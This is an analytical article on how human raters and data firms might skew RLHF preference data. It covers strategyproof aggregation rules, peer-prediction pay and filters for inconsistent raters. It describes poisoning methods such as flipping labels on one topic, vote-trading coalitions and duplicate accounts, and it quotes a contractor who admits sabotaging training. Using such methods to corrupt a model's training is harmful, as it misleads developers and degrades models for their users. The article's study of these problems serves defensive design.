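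A rater who gains no money from the model could still manipulate it out of political or moral conviction. The ultimatum experiments suggest that some people will change their answers to teach an AI fairness, and a rater might do the same for a party or a cause.

Expert raters may have a professional stake in the answers they rate. A lawyer who marks down an answer for not recommending a lawyer may want to protect the user, the profession's income, or both. A doctor who consults for a drug company might favour answers that mention its product. Both examples are hypothetical. Raters who expect the finished model to compete for their work also have a reason to make it worse, and the union's report lists training AI to automate jobs as one of the risks that data workers face.

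### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A data firm can influence ratings more than any single rater can, because it recruits the raters, checks their work and handles the results. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a data firm whose customers included several of Meta's competitors. Metz puts the price at $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead a new AI unit at Meta.

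Competitors reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year, but five sources told Reuters that Google now planned to cut ties. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI ended its work with Scale too, though its spokesperson said it had begun to do so before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, so the deal probably sped up some changes already under way.

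The customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to label, and the sources said the customers were worried that Meta could learn their research plans. Nobody in these reports accuses Scale or Meta of skewing a customer's ratings.

Scale's response also focused on confidentiality. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would have no access to customers' confidential information. They said Wang would stay on Scale's board but take no part in daily operations, and that the firm's rules included recusal for conflicts of interest. Meta's stake is non-voting, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale AI (2026) named Wang as chairman of its board in a July 2026 press release.

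Meta would still gain commercially if a competitor's model got worse. A data firm could cause this without getting any rater to lie, for instance by reversing the labels on one topic after collecting them, as in Entezami and Naseh's experiment with an outside training platform. But Scale had a lot to lose. Google alone spent about $150 million with it in 2024, roughly 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and could leave quickly because of how data-labelling contracts work.

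Several of Meta's competitors did stop using Scale, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*, which covers dozens of job cuts in 2026 to the team that serves large AI developers. A data firm whose customers can leave this easily has a strong reason to appear neutral. But customers punish only what they can see or suspect, and they might miss a small bias on one topic.

### A developer's instructions and a rater's own agenda

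Developers influence ratings openly by telling raters what to prefer. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, which reprints a Business Insider investigation, describes a training document that tells the tutors working on xAI's chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to CBS News, xAI's onboarding documents also said Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

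A tutor who follows these instructions isn't misreporting, even if they personally prefer the other answer. xAI pays them to apply its standard, so the honest report is the answer they believe best meets it. A tutor with a separate agenda would choose an answer they believe fails the standard.

Vague instructions make it harder to tell honest disagreement from manipulation. In one guide, OpenAI asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two raters can honestly disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, and a rater who wants to promote some other feature of an answer can claim that the answer was warmer.

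A finished model's political slant doesn't reveal its cause. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. That slant could have come from the text the model first learned from, OpenAI's instructions, raters' sincere views or their deliberate misreports. Grok 4.3 also gave one-sided answers that leaned left more often than right, so a model's politics can be a poor guide even to what its developer told the raters.

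### Known cases

A limited search of news reports and research, up to October 2026, found one paid rater who admits to choosing bad answers on purpose, but no confirmed case of paid raters skewing preferences for commercial or political ends.

The only admission comes from a contractor who has helped train models for several companies. They told Cox that they either choose answers at random, without paying attention, or deliberately choose the worst one to sabotage the training. They added, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes," because hundreds of other people also rate answers. International Business Times Australia also quotes the contractor as feeling that they are "getting paid to make AI worse".

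This account is anonymous and rests on the contractor's own word. It fits poisoning better than strategic manipulation, because the contractor wants models to get worse and doesn't describe any particular answers they want to promote. The contractor's doubt about the effect is reasonable, since one rater among hundreds judging the same pairs can hardly change the result.

The lack of other cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Developers keep most of their preference data private, the contractors whom Cox interviewed weren't allowed to talk to the press, and a company that caught a rater steering its model would have little reason to announce it. If there had been twenty cases, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 67 percent chance that none had come to light. Steering is also harder to notice than chatbot use, which leaves traces that colleagues recognise,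 because the ratings of someone steering a model look like sincere opinions.

### Four raters who leave the same labels

A developer with complete records might not recognise a strategic rater either. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs of answers about tax policy. In each pair, one answer is balanced and the other favours a political party. Most raters prefer the balanced answers, but this one chooses the partisan answer eight times. Any of these people could have produced those labels:

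- A strategic rater thinks the balanced answers are better but wants the public to hear the party's case.
- A sincere member of a minority thinks the partisan answers are better.
- A careless worker always clicks the answer on the left, and the partisan answer happened to be there eight times.
- Someone with no opinion on tax policy picked an answer each time because the task required one.

In a large project, a rater who always clicks left or picks arbitrarily could plausibly look partisan by chance. If the order of the answers is random, such a rater has a 5.5 percent chance of choosing the partisan answer at least eight times out of ten. Among 2,000 such raters, about 109 would do so.

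Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. Preference labels alone can't distinguish a strategic rater from an honest one. A strategic rater chooses as if they scored the answers differently than they really do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater whose true scores matched the pretended ones would make the same choices with the same probability. This holds for every pair of answers, so collecting more choices from the same rater under the same conditions doesn't help. The developer needs other information, such as how the rater behaves when they have nothing to gain.

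### Asking the same question twice

Careless raters and those without opinions are easier to find. A developer can show them the same pair later with the order reversed. A rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time, and one who picks at random will do so half the time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions of this kind in two existing datasets. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

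Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, which are answers given without holding any opinion. Survey researchers have studied these since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that some people's answers to political questions changed almost at random from one interview to the next. In another 14 cases, Ghafouri and colleagues thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores, and the proportions apply only to ratings that had proved inconsistent.

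In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 36 percent of all PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent. This figure is harder to interpret because they judged the prompts in more than half of those comparisons to differ in harm.

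Repeating an item can't reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive, because the rater will give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for differences in interpretation by interviewing raters or comparing how groups of raters respond to the same items.

None of the four categories that Ghafouri and colleagues use covers strategic misreports, and a strategic rater can answer consistently. A rater who always promotes the same party would look like someone with a genuine preference. Removing inconsistent raters could increase the strategic rater's influence. Suppose honest raters choose the balanced answer 73 percent of the time. If each choice is independent, they will repeat their earlier choice only 61 percent of the time. A developer who shows ten pairs twice and keeps only raters who repeat at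 least seven choices would then keep the strategic rater and remove many honest ones.

| Type of rater | Chance of repeating a choice | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a mild preference | 61% | 40% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | 17% |
| Strategic, always choosing the partisan answer | 100% | 100% |

If 10 of 100 raters are strategic and the rest are honest, about 46 of the 100 pass, and the strategic raters' share rises from 10 to 22 percent. The developer could reduce this effect by repeating pairs in which one answer is clearly better, since honest raters contradict themselves less often on those. But such pairs are less useful for finding people who have no opinion on difficult questions.

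Stress or hours of distressing material may also change which answers raters prefer as they work, though there is no direct evidence of this yet. If many raters work under the same conditions, their choices could change in the same direction, so the effect wouldn't average out. From the labels alone, it might look like a coordinated campaign. A developer could test the hypothesis by repeating some pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift and deciding at random which raters see the distressing material first.

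### Random assignment and rater identifiers

When raters choose their own tasks, differences between their ratings may reflect only the prompts they picked. Random assignment removes this explanation and also lets a developer check a data firm. The developer could draw two random sets of answer pairs from the same pool and send each set to a different firm, without revealing which models wrote the answers. With 1,000 independent choices from each firm, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points in how often raters chose a given kind of answer would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

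Such a gap would show that the choice of supplier matters, but it could arise innocently, because firms recruit different people and train them differently. Paying a randomly chosen group of raters a bonus tied to the finished model's behaviour would better isolate the effect of strategy. Even then, the developer could only measure how much the group's ratings had changed overall and couldn't identify which raters had lied.

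If an identifier links all of a rater's choices, a developer can look for other patterns. It could notice that a rater agrees with colleagues on every topic except one, or that fifty new accounts make the same unusual choices in the same week. If it also knew the raters' employers, it could check whether people from a drug company favour that company's products. These patterns would be reasons to investigate but not proof of manipulation, because a sincere expert could disagree with colleagues on one topic or favour an employer's products, and raters who had the same ordinary training could make the same unusual choices.

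Outside researchers usually can't look for such patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person, and often lack the timing data needed to study changes. Identifiers also reduce raters' privacy, so the French public arena compar:IA avoids lasting ones.

### When filters remove honest raters

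When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They calculated this using small groups of raters, which they say are typical of RLHF.

The flips occurred because inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a 13-point shift from filtering. But if the two halves were equal in size and rated the same prompts, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by 6.6 points, which is still a large effect for a choice of filter.

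Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered ratings would train a better reward model. They conclude that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They also couldn't predict it well from raters' demographic, ideological or psychological characteristics, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when recruiting.

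The scoring scale may explain part of the gap. A rater who gives almost every prompt 95 out of 100 has less room to contradict themselves than one who uses the whole scale. A consistency filter could therefore keep the strictest raters even if their judgement was no better than anyone else's.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard or downweight ratings from people with no opinion, treat views formed on the spot with caution, rewrite the task if people misunderstood it, and keep genuine disagreements. They concede that running all the necessary checks is expensive and suggest repeating only a small subset of items. The remedies depend on classifying each rating correctly, which took judgement even in the 44 cases from PRISM.

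Filters based on agreement with other raters are more likely to remove sincere raters who hold a minority view. Suppose three people judge each pair on a question of values, and 20 percent of all raters hold the minority view. A minority rater will be outvoted by the other two on 64 percent of pairs, and a majority rater on 4 percent. If the developer removes everyone who is outvoted on more than half of 50 pairs, it will lose about 97 percent of the minority and almost none of the majority. The remaining ratings would look nearly unanimous, although a fifth of the original raters held the minority view.

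Such a filter can also create the dishonesty it is supposed to catch. The union's report lists losing access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' problems. A rater who depends on the income and doesn't know how the firm judges them has a reason to choose whatever they think other raters will choose, even if they don't care how the finished model behaves.

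## Training rules that reward honest rating

A developer who wants honest ratings can change how the learner combines them. Pooled RLHF and methods that add up separately fitted rewards both give raters some reason to misreport. A theorem from the 1970s limits how much any other rule can improve on these methods.

### The limit from voting theory

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved the theorem independently. It covers any voting rule that always names one winner, lets voters rank the options in any order, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets their favourite of the options that can win, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not apply to the median of the heating hours because preferences there are restricted. For example, nobody who wants 2 hours would rather have 9 than 4.

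In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this type must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or allows only two fixed options to win. If the rule must also choose any option that everybody ranks first, the only possible rule is random dictatorship.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to show that a strategyproof RLHF method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

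1. Take an election with $k$ voters and at least four options. Treat each option as a possible output for a single prompt and each voter as a rater. A rater's favourite output is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing.
2. Run the RLHF method and call the output it chooses the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
3. Suppose the method always achieved more than $1/k$ of the best welfare. When all raters have the same ranking, it would have to choose one of their top two outputs, because the others are nearly worthless. At most one output could then never win, so at least three can, and by the theorem the rule is a dictatorship.
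4. A dictatorship can do very badly. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictatorship achieves a total of 1, when almost $k$ was possible. This contradicts step 3.

With ten raters, the guarantee is therefore at most a tenth of the best welfare, and collecting more comparisons does not raise it.

The proof has a gap in its treatment of lotteries. It assumes that a rule based on one rater's ballot must choose that rater's favourite. But a rule that picks a rater at random and tosses a coin between their top two outputs is also strategyproof, and it achieves about half of the best welfare in the case that the proof uses. This rule fails if the output that everyone likes is third on each list instead of second, so the limit may well hold for lotteries, but the proof needs a change of this kind to show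 it.

The theorem also applies when a neural network combines the ratings. An and Du point out that a deterministic learned rule can still be manipulated in principle, unless it is a dictatorship or too few options can win for the theorem to apply.

### Taking medians of fitted preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round the limit by restricting which outcomes are possible. They assume, as in their earlier examples, that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.)

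1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the rater's choices.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Work out how well each policy would do under the plausible median that is worst for it, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

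Suppose three raters care about two features, detail and friendliness, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. These are their true weights.

| | Detail | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | −4 |
| Second rater | 1 | 2 |
| Third rater | −2 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ⅓ | −⅓ |

If the learner has the exact weights, it sets both features to 1, because both medians are positive. The first rater's utility is then 2 − 4 = −2, the second's is 3 and the third's is −1. The first rater strongly dislikes friendly answers but cannot prevent them, because the median of −4, 2 and 1 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the first rater reported −400.

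A learner that used the averages would produce detailed, unfriendly answers, which are worth −1 to the second rater. That rater could report a friendliness weight of 4 instead of 2, which would make the average friendliness weight positive and raise their utility to 3.

The median rule resists exaggeration because only the sign of each median affects the policy. With an odd number of raters, it amounts to a majority vote on each feature, which makes it less efficient than honest averaging. The three utilities sum to 0 under the median rule and to 2 under honest averaging, which takes into account how much the first rater minds.

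When the learner is uncertain about the weights, raters again have some incentive to exaggerate. If the learner knows each friendliness weight only to within 1.5, the median could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5. Because the median could be negative, friendly answers might do harm, so the cautious policy sets friendliness to 0. If the third rater exaggerates their weight from 1 to 3, the lowest plausible median rises to 0.5, the policy sets friendliness to 1, and the third rater gains 1.

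In this example, such exaggeration reduces social welfare. The three friendliness weights add up to −1, so welfare falls by 1 when the answers become friendly. This contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues, who argue that the exaggeration cannot reduce welfare because it only helps the learner get the sign of the median right.

### How much the bounds promise

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is

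$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons each rater supplies. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the policies the learner might choose. It is large if, for example, the rater never compared answers that differed in friendliness. The comparisons have to cover every possible policy because a lie could lead the learner to any of them.

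The factor $C$ doesn't depend on the amount of data, but it grows exponentially with the largest utility an output can have. $C$ includes a factor of about 5 when that utility is 1, and about 150 when it is 5. A rater with very strong preferences makes nearly the same choices as one with slightly weaker preferences, so their choices reveal little about the difference.

Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. In the data on chatbot answers that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, 2,387 raters supplied about 57 comparisons each, and the fitted preferences have 15 features. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the square root alone is 0.67. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,600 comparisons per rater, or 130 hours of work at three minutes each. Raters might gain much less by lying than the bound allows, but with realistic amounts of data the bound does not show that the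 gain is small.

The second guarantee concerns the loss of social welfare compared with the best policy. If all raters are honest, the loss is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the worst-placed rater's comparisons cover the best policy. (The two constants called $C$ need not be equal.) The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from errors in the estimated weights.

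Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubled the number of raters would need at least four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term from growing. The factor $k$ may come from the method of proof, though, because for a single feature the median's error is never larger than the largest error among the raters' estimates, however many raters there are.

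The first term has a more serious problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, but this is false when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 90 percent of raters have a friendliness weight of −0.1 and 10 percent have a weight of 2. The average is 0.11 and the median is −0.1. The median rule makes the answers unfriendly, so average utility is −0.11 instead of the 0.11 that friendly answers would give, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs an extra assumption, such as preferences being spread symmetrically around their average.

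### What the median method assumes

The policy must be able to combine any achievable level of one feature with any achievable level of the others. The achievable outcomes then fill a box, so the learner can decide each feature separately.

Without a box, a rater can misreport the weight of one feature to gain more from another. Suppose an answer can be either detailed or friendly but not both, and the learner chooses the feature with the higher median, with ties going to detail. In the example both medians are 1, so the learner chooses the detailed answer, which is worth 1 to the second rater. If that rater reports a detail weight of 0.5, the median for detail drops to 0.5 and the learner chooses the friendly answer, which is worth 2 to them. The proof of the $1/k$ limit relies on the same kind of conflict, because each output has its own feature and choosing one output means giving up the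 other features.

The method also requires each rater's utility to be a weighted sum of known features. A developer could approximate this by freezing a language model's internal representation of an answer and fitting a set of weights to it for each rater. If later training changes the representation, the guarantee is no longer exact.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as a false set of weights, which the rater then follows in every comparison. A real rater might instead answer 90 comparisons honestly and lie about 10. The proof seems to also cover this case, because it compares honesty with any confidence set that a rater's answers could produce. The comparisons must be fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not apply to users who write their own prompts.

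### A vote on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues take votes on queries instead of features. A query is again a prompt with two possible outputs. For each query, the learner uses each rater's fitted preferences to predict which output that rater would choose, and counts the prediction as the rater's vote. The votes then determine how likely the model is to produce each output.

The designer can use a simple majority or set a different threshold for each query, for example requiring two-thirds support before a medical answer departs from a cautious default. An extra vote for an output must never make that output less likely, and a unanimous vote must determine the output.

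All such rules are strategyproof. A rater's expected utility is a sum over queries, and on each query a vote for the output they prefer can only help them. A single honest report casts that vote on every query. Exaggerating a preference has no effect, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers an output.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also say that every strategyproof rule in this setting works as if each rater had a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other raters' reports, and the learner picked that rater's favourite item from it. In the three-rater example, the other two raters' weights force the answers to be friendly, so the first rater's menu contains only friendly answers with more or less detail. Lying cannot add unfriendly answers to the menu, but it can cause the learner to pick an item the rater likes less.

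The rule needs queries with only two outputs, though it does not need a box. A language model can give a huge number of answers to a prompt, so majority votes between pairs of answers may not produce a winner. If one rater ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

### Random dictatorship in one model

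Under random dictatorship, the learner picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants. With language models, the learner could train a separate model for each rater and pick one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected utility as those separate models would.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer output A to output B. A lottery that gives each rater an equal chance of being chosen produces A 70 percent of the time. A single model that chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula does the same if A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. With many queries and few features, the single model may differ from the lottery on individual queries, as pooled RLHF can, but everyone's expected utility is still the same as under the lottery. In some cases, such as when all raters agree on everything, an exact match would require infinite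 scores, so a real model can only come close.

Pooled RLHF already resembles random dictatorship, except that hesitant raters can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Random dictatorship removes this incentive because the learner infers which output a rater prefers and gives that output the rater's full weight, even if the rater is hesitant.

This works only if the learner infers each rater's reported preferences correctly. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the learner knows these preferences and do not model estimation errors. With few comparisons per rater, the learner might sometimes place a hesitant rater on the wrong side. Raters could make this less likely by choosing more consistently, so a small incentive to exaggerate would probably return, as it does under the median method.

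The designer also has to fix each rater's chance of selection before seeing any reports. Raters don't need to know these chances, since honesty is a best choice whatever the chances are.

### Welfare in theory and on four datasets

Voting on queries and random dictatorship both ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 raters each prefer A to B by 1, and the other ten each prefer B to A by 10. Always producing B is best, and gives the raters 5 more in total than choosing by coin toss. Random dictatorship produces A 90 percent of the time and gives them 4 less than the coin toss. A majority vote always produces A and gives them 5 less than the coin toss.

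Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the probabilities in the lottery, random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare for some sets of preferences.

They then estimated the loss on four existing datasets of people's preferences, giving every person an equal chance in the lottery. The margin in the table is the average gap between the share of people who favour the more popular option and the share who favour the other.

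| What people chose between | Average margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (2,387 raters) | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims of an unavoidable car crash | 41 points | 41.8% |

The losses stayed limited because large groups with weak preferences did not generally oppose small groups with strong ones. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much each one mattered.

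Disagreement alone still reduces welfare under the lottery. If every query split people 80 to 20 and everyone felt equally strongly, the lottery would lose 40 percent of the best welfare. For chatbot answers, which had the same average margin, the loss was only 26 percent, perhaps because people agreed more when more was at stake. A majority vote would lose nothing in the 80-to-20 case, so it might also do better on real data, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

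These percentages depend on comparing how much different people care, which the researchers inferred mainly from how consistently each person chose. For chatbot answers, the fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5 percent of the choices held back for testing. Allowing for more complex preferences changed the welfare results only slightly. The researchers also assumed that everyone chose honestly.

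Some raters of chatbot answers did worse under each of random dictatorship, pooled RLHF, and the policy with the highest social welfare than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee each rater a minimum utility, though this lowers the average. But a rater could then get more weight by pretending to be worse off than they are, as under MaxMin-RLHF.

### How this fits with the 1/k limit

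For 2,387 raters, the worst-case limit of $1/k$ is about 0.04 percent. Random dictatorship kept 74 percent of the best welfare in the chatbot data, which were far from the worst case.

One paper puts the limit at $1/k$ while the other finds no positive guarantee because they measure utility differently. In the proof of the $1/k$ limit, every rater's favourite output is worth 1 and no output is worth less than 0. On that scale, random dictatorship with equal chances guarantees $1/k$, because the rater it draws gets 1, so the total is at least 1, and the best possible total is $k$. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a coin toss and don't cap how strongly a rater can feel, so one rater's loss can cancel another's gain and there is no positive guarantee.

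The papers also allow different preferences and choices from those the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. It does not cover a query with two outputs or a box in which the learner decides each feature separately. Majority votes and medians can therefore be strategyproof without giving one rater all the power.

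### Coalitions

All three rules protect against a single liar, but two raters who want different things can gain by trading votes. In the three-rater example, the median method gives the first rater a utility of −2 and the third a utility of −1. The first cares more about friendliness and the third more about detail. Suppose the first agrees to report a dislike of detail, and in return the third reports a dislike of friendliness. Both medians turn negative, and the policy produces curt, unfriendly answers. The first rater's utility rises to 2 and the third's to 1, while the second's falls from 3 to −3.

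The same trade works if detail and friendliness are separate queries and the learner decides each by majority vote. It also works under random dictatorship, where each rater gains or loses a third as much.

Such deals are hard to keep. If the first rater reports honestly while the third sticks to the agreement, the answers become detailed and unfriendly, and the first rater gets 6 instead of 2. Under a strategyproof rule, honesty is a best choice whatever the others do, so no member of a coalition loses by breaking the deal. The members also have to know each other's preferences and find someone with the opposite priorities.

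When the learner knows the reported preferences exactly, a group that agrees on everything cannot gain by lying under these rules, because its members already cast all their votes for the side they prefer. This is an advantage over Borda count, under which like-minded raters can help their favourite by ranking its rival lower than they really would.

An and Du list resistance to coalitions as an open problem for learned voting rules. They suggest testing rules against groups of realistic size that have limited information. They also describe a neural-network election rule that its designers trained against simulated attackers. Such training might make manipulation succeed less often, but a rule can seem more resistant than it is. An and Du report that some learned auctions appeared to give bidders no reason to lie until researchers searched harder for profitable lies.

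### Duplicate accounts

A person who controls several accounts doesn't have to worry about betrayal and may not need to lie. If the first rater opens two more accounts and reports the same honest weights from each, the friendliness weights become −4, −4, −4, 1 and 2. The median becomes −4, so the answers are detailed and unfriendly, and the first rater gets 6. Strategyproofness does not prevent this because it covers only what each account reports, not how many accounts a person opens.

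Fake accounts affect majority votes and lotteries differently. Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 on a query. Under majority rule, adding 20 fake accounts to the minority side produces a tie, and adding 21 gives it a majority. Under random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen rater, one fake account raises the minority's chance of winning from 40 to 40.6 percent, and 21 raise it to 50.4 percent.

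Rules that count every account equally also reward people for splitting their work across several accounts. In pooled RLHF, a rater's influence depends on how many comparisons they supply, so spreading 500 comparisons over ten accounts gains nothing. Under random dictatorship, where each account has an equal chance of being drawn, the same split makes that person ten times as likely to have one of their accounts drawn. A developer could require a minimum number of comparisons per account, and a minimum of 57 would take a cheat about three hours for each account.

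A firmer solution is to weight people instead of accounts. The lottery lets the designer choose any weights in advance, so accounts from one data firm could share a fixed total weight. This is practical when the developer knows who its raters are, but a site that lets anonymous users vote can't tell ten people from one person with ten accounts.

### Use in language models

Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues trained a language model with their rules, and neither group reports that a developer has done so. The first paper contains proofs and no experiments. The second uses fitted preferences to compute what each rule would choose.

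Of the methods in common use, pooled RLHF comes closest to a rule that rewards honest rating, and it matches random dictatorship under idealised conditions. Developers could move closer to those conditions by assigning queries evenly, without fitting separate preferences for each rater. The median method and the vote on each query would require larger changes, including a lasting identifier for every rater and many more comparisons from each.

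## Paying raters for honest answers

Unlike a strategyproof training rule, pay can give raters a reason to take care, as long as honest answers earn more than false ones. Rewarding honesty this way is easy when the truth comes out later, as it does for weather forecasts. But nobody can look up which of two chatbot answers a rater really prefers, so the developer has to compare the report with something else, such as another rater's report or an expert's opinion.

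### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) uses an example about product reviews to explain why this can fail. The same numbers work for a chatbot.

Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are good and half are poor. Raters find a good answer helpful 85 percent of the time and a poor one 45 percent of the time, so they find 65 percent of all answers helpful. A rater who finds an answer unhelpful has some evidence that it is poor, but another rater still has a 54 percent chance of finding it helpful. If the developer pays raters for agreeing with each other, the first rater does better by saying "helpful", and the developer never hears about the bad experience.

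### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed a different payment method called peer prediction. The developer treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays the rater according to the quality of that forecast.

1. A rater reports whether an answer was helpful.
2. The developer calculates how likely a partner, another rater of the same answer, is to say "helpful". The probability is 71 percent if the rater said "helpful" and 54 percent if the rater said "unhelpful".
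3. The rater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the partner's actual report.

| The rater's report | Score if the partner says "helpful" | Score if the partner says "unhelpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Unhelpful | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If the rater who found the answer unhelpful has an honest partner, an honest report has an expected score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69. Saying "helpful" has an expected score of 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75. The lie scores better when the partner says "helpful", but worse by a larger margin when the partner doesn't. A rater who found the answer helpful also does best by saying so.

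The developer can turn the scores into pay by choosing a fixed amount and a rate per point. At $2 plus $1 per point, the rater who found the answer unhelpful expects to earn $1.31 by being honest and $1.25 by lying. Raters have to trust the developer's calculation but don't need to do it themselves.

Because honesty is strictly better than lying here, a developer can scale up the rewards until they make up for the effort of finding the right rating, as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out. The increase may have to be large. Someone who doesn't read the answer does best by saying "helpful", with an expected score of −0.656, while someone who reads it and reports honestly expects −0.632. If reading takes three minutes, worth $1 at $20 an hour, each point has to be worth more than $41 for the rater to gain by reading. The pay for one rating would then vary by up to $37 depending on what a single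 partner said. Scoring each rater against several partners and paying the average would reduce this variation.

The developer also needs to know the probabilities in the example. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, separately for groups with different tastes. A rater who knows something the developer doesn't can still gain by lying. For instance, one who knows that the partner hates jokes could report a funny answer as unhelpful, even after enjoying it.

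### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is a best choice under peer prediction only if the partner is honest too. Suppose every rater says "helpful" without reading anything. A rater who does the same scores −0.34 every time, while one who says "unhelpful" scores −0.62, so no rater gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty, which averages −0.63. At $41 per point, each rater would earn about $12 more per rating for less work.

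*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes such equilibria as one of the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the developer has to know the probabilities in advance. The paper also cites laboratory research in which people did not always tell the truth under peer prediction, and suggests that multiple equilibria may be part of the reason. Miller and colleagues, however, cite a 1989 experiment with a simpler scoring rule, in which participants learned through training and feedback that honesty paid best.

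One remedy is to fix the total pay. If there are at least three raters, the developer can deduct another rater's score from each rater's own. The raters then can't all earn more by saying "helpful", though doing so would still save them effort. Another remedy is to choose the scoring rule more carefully. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) classifies all the equilibria for yes-or-no reports, and proves that a modified version of peer prediction can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other.

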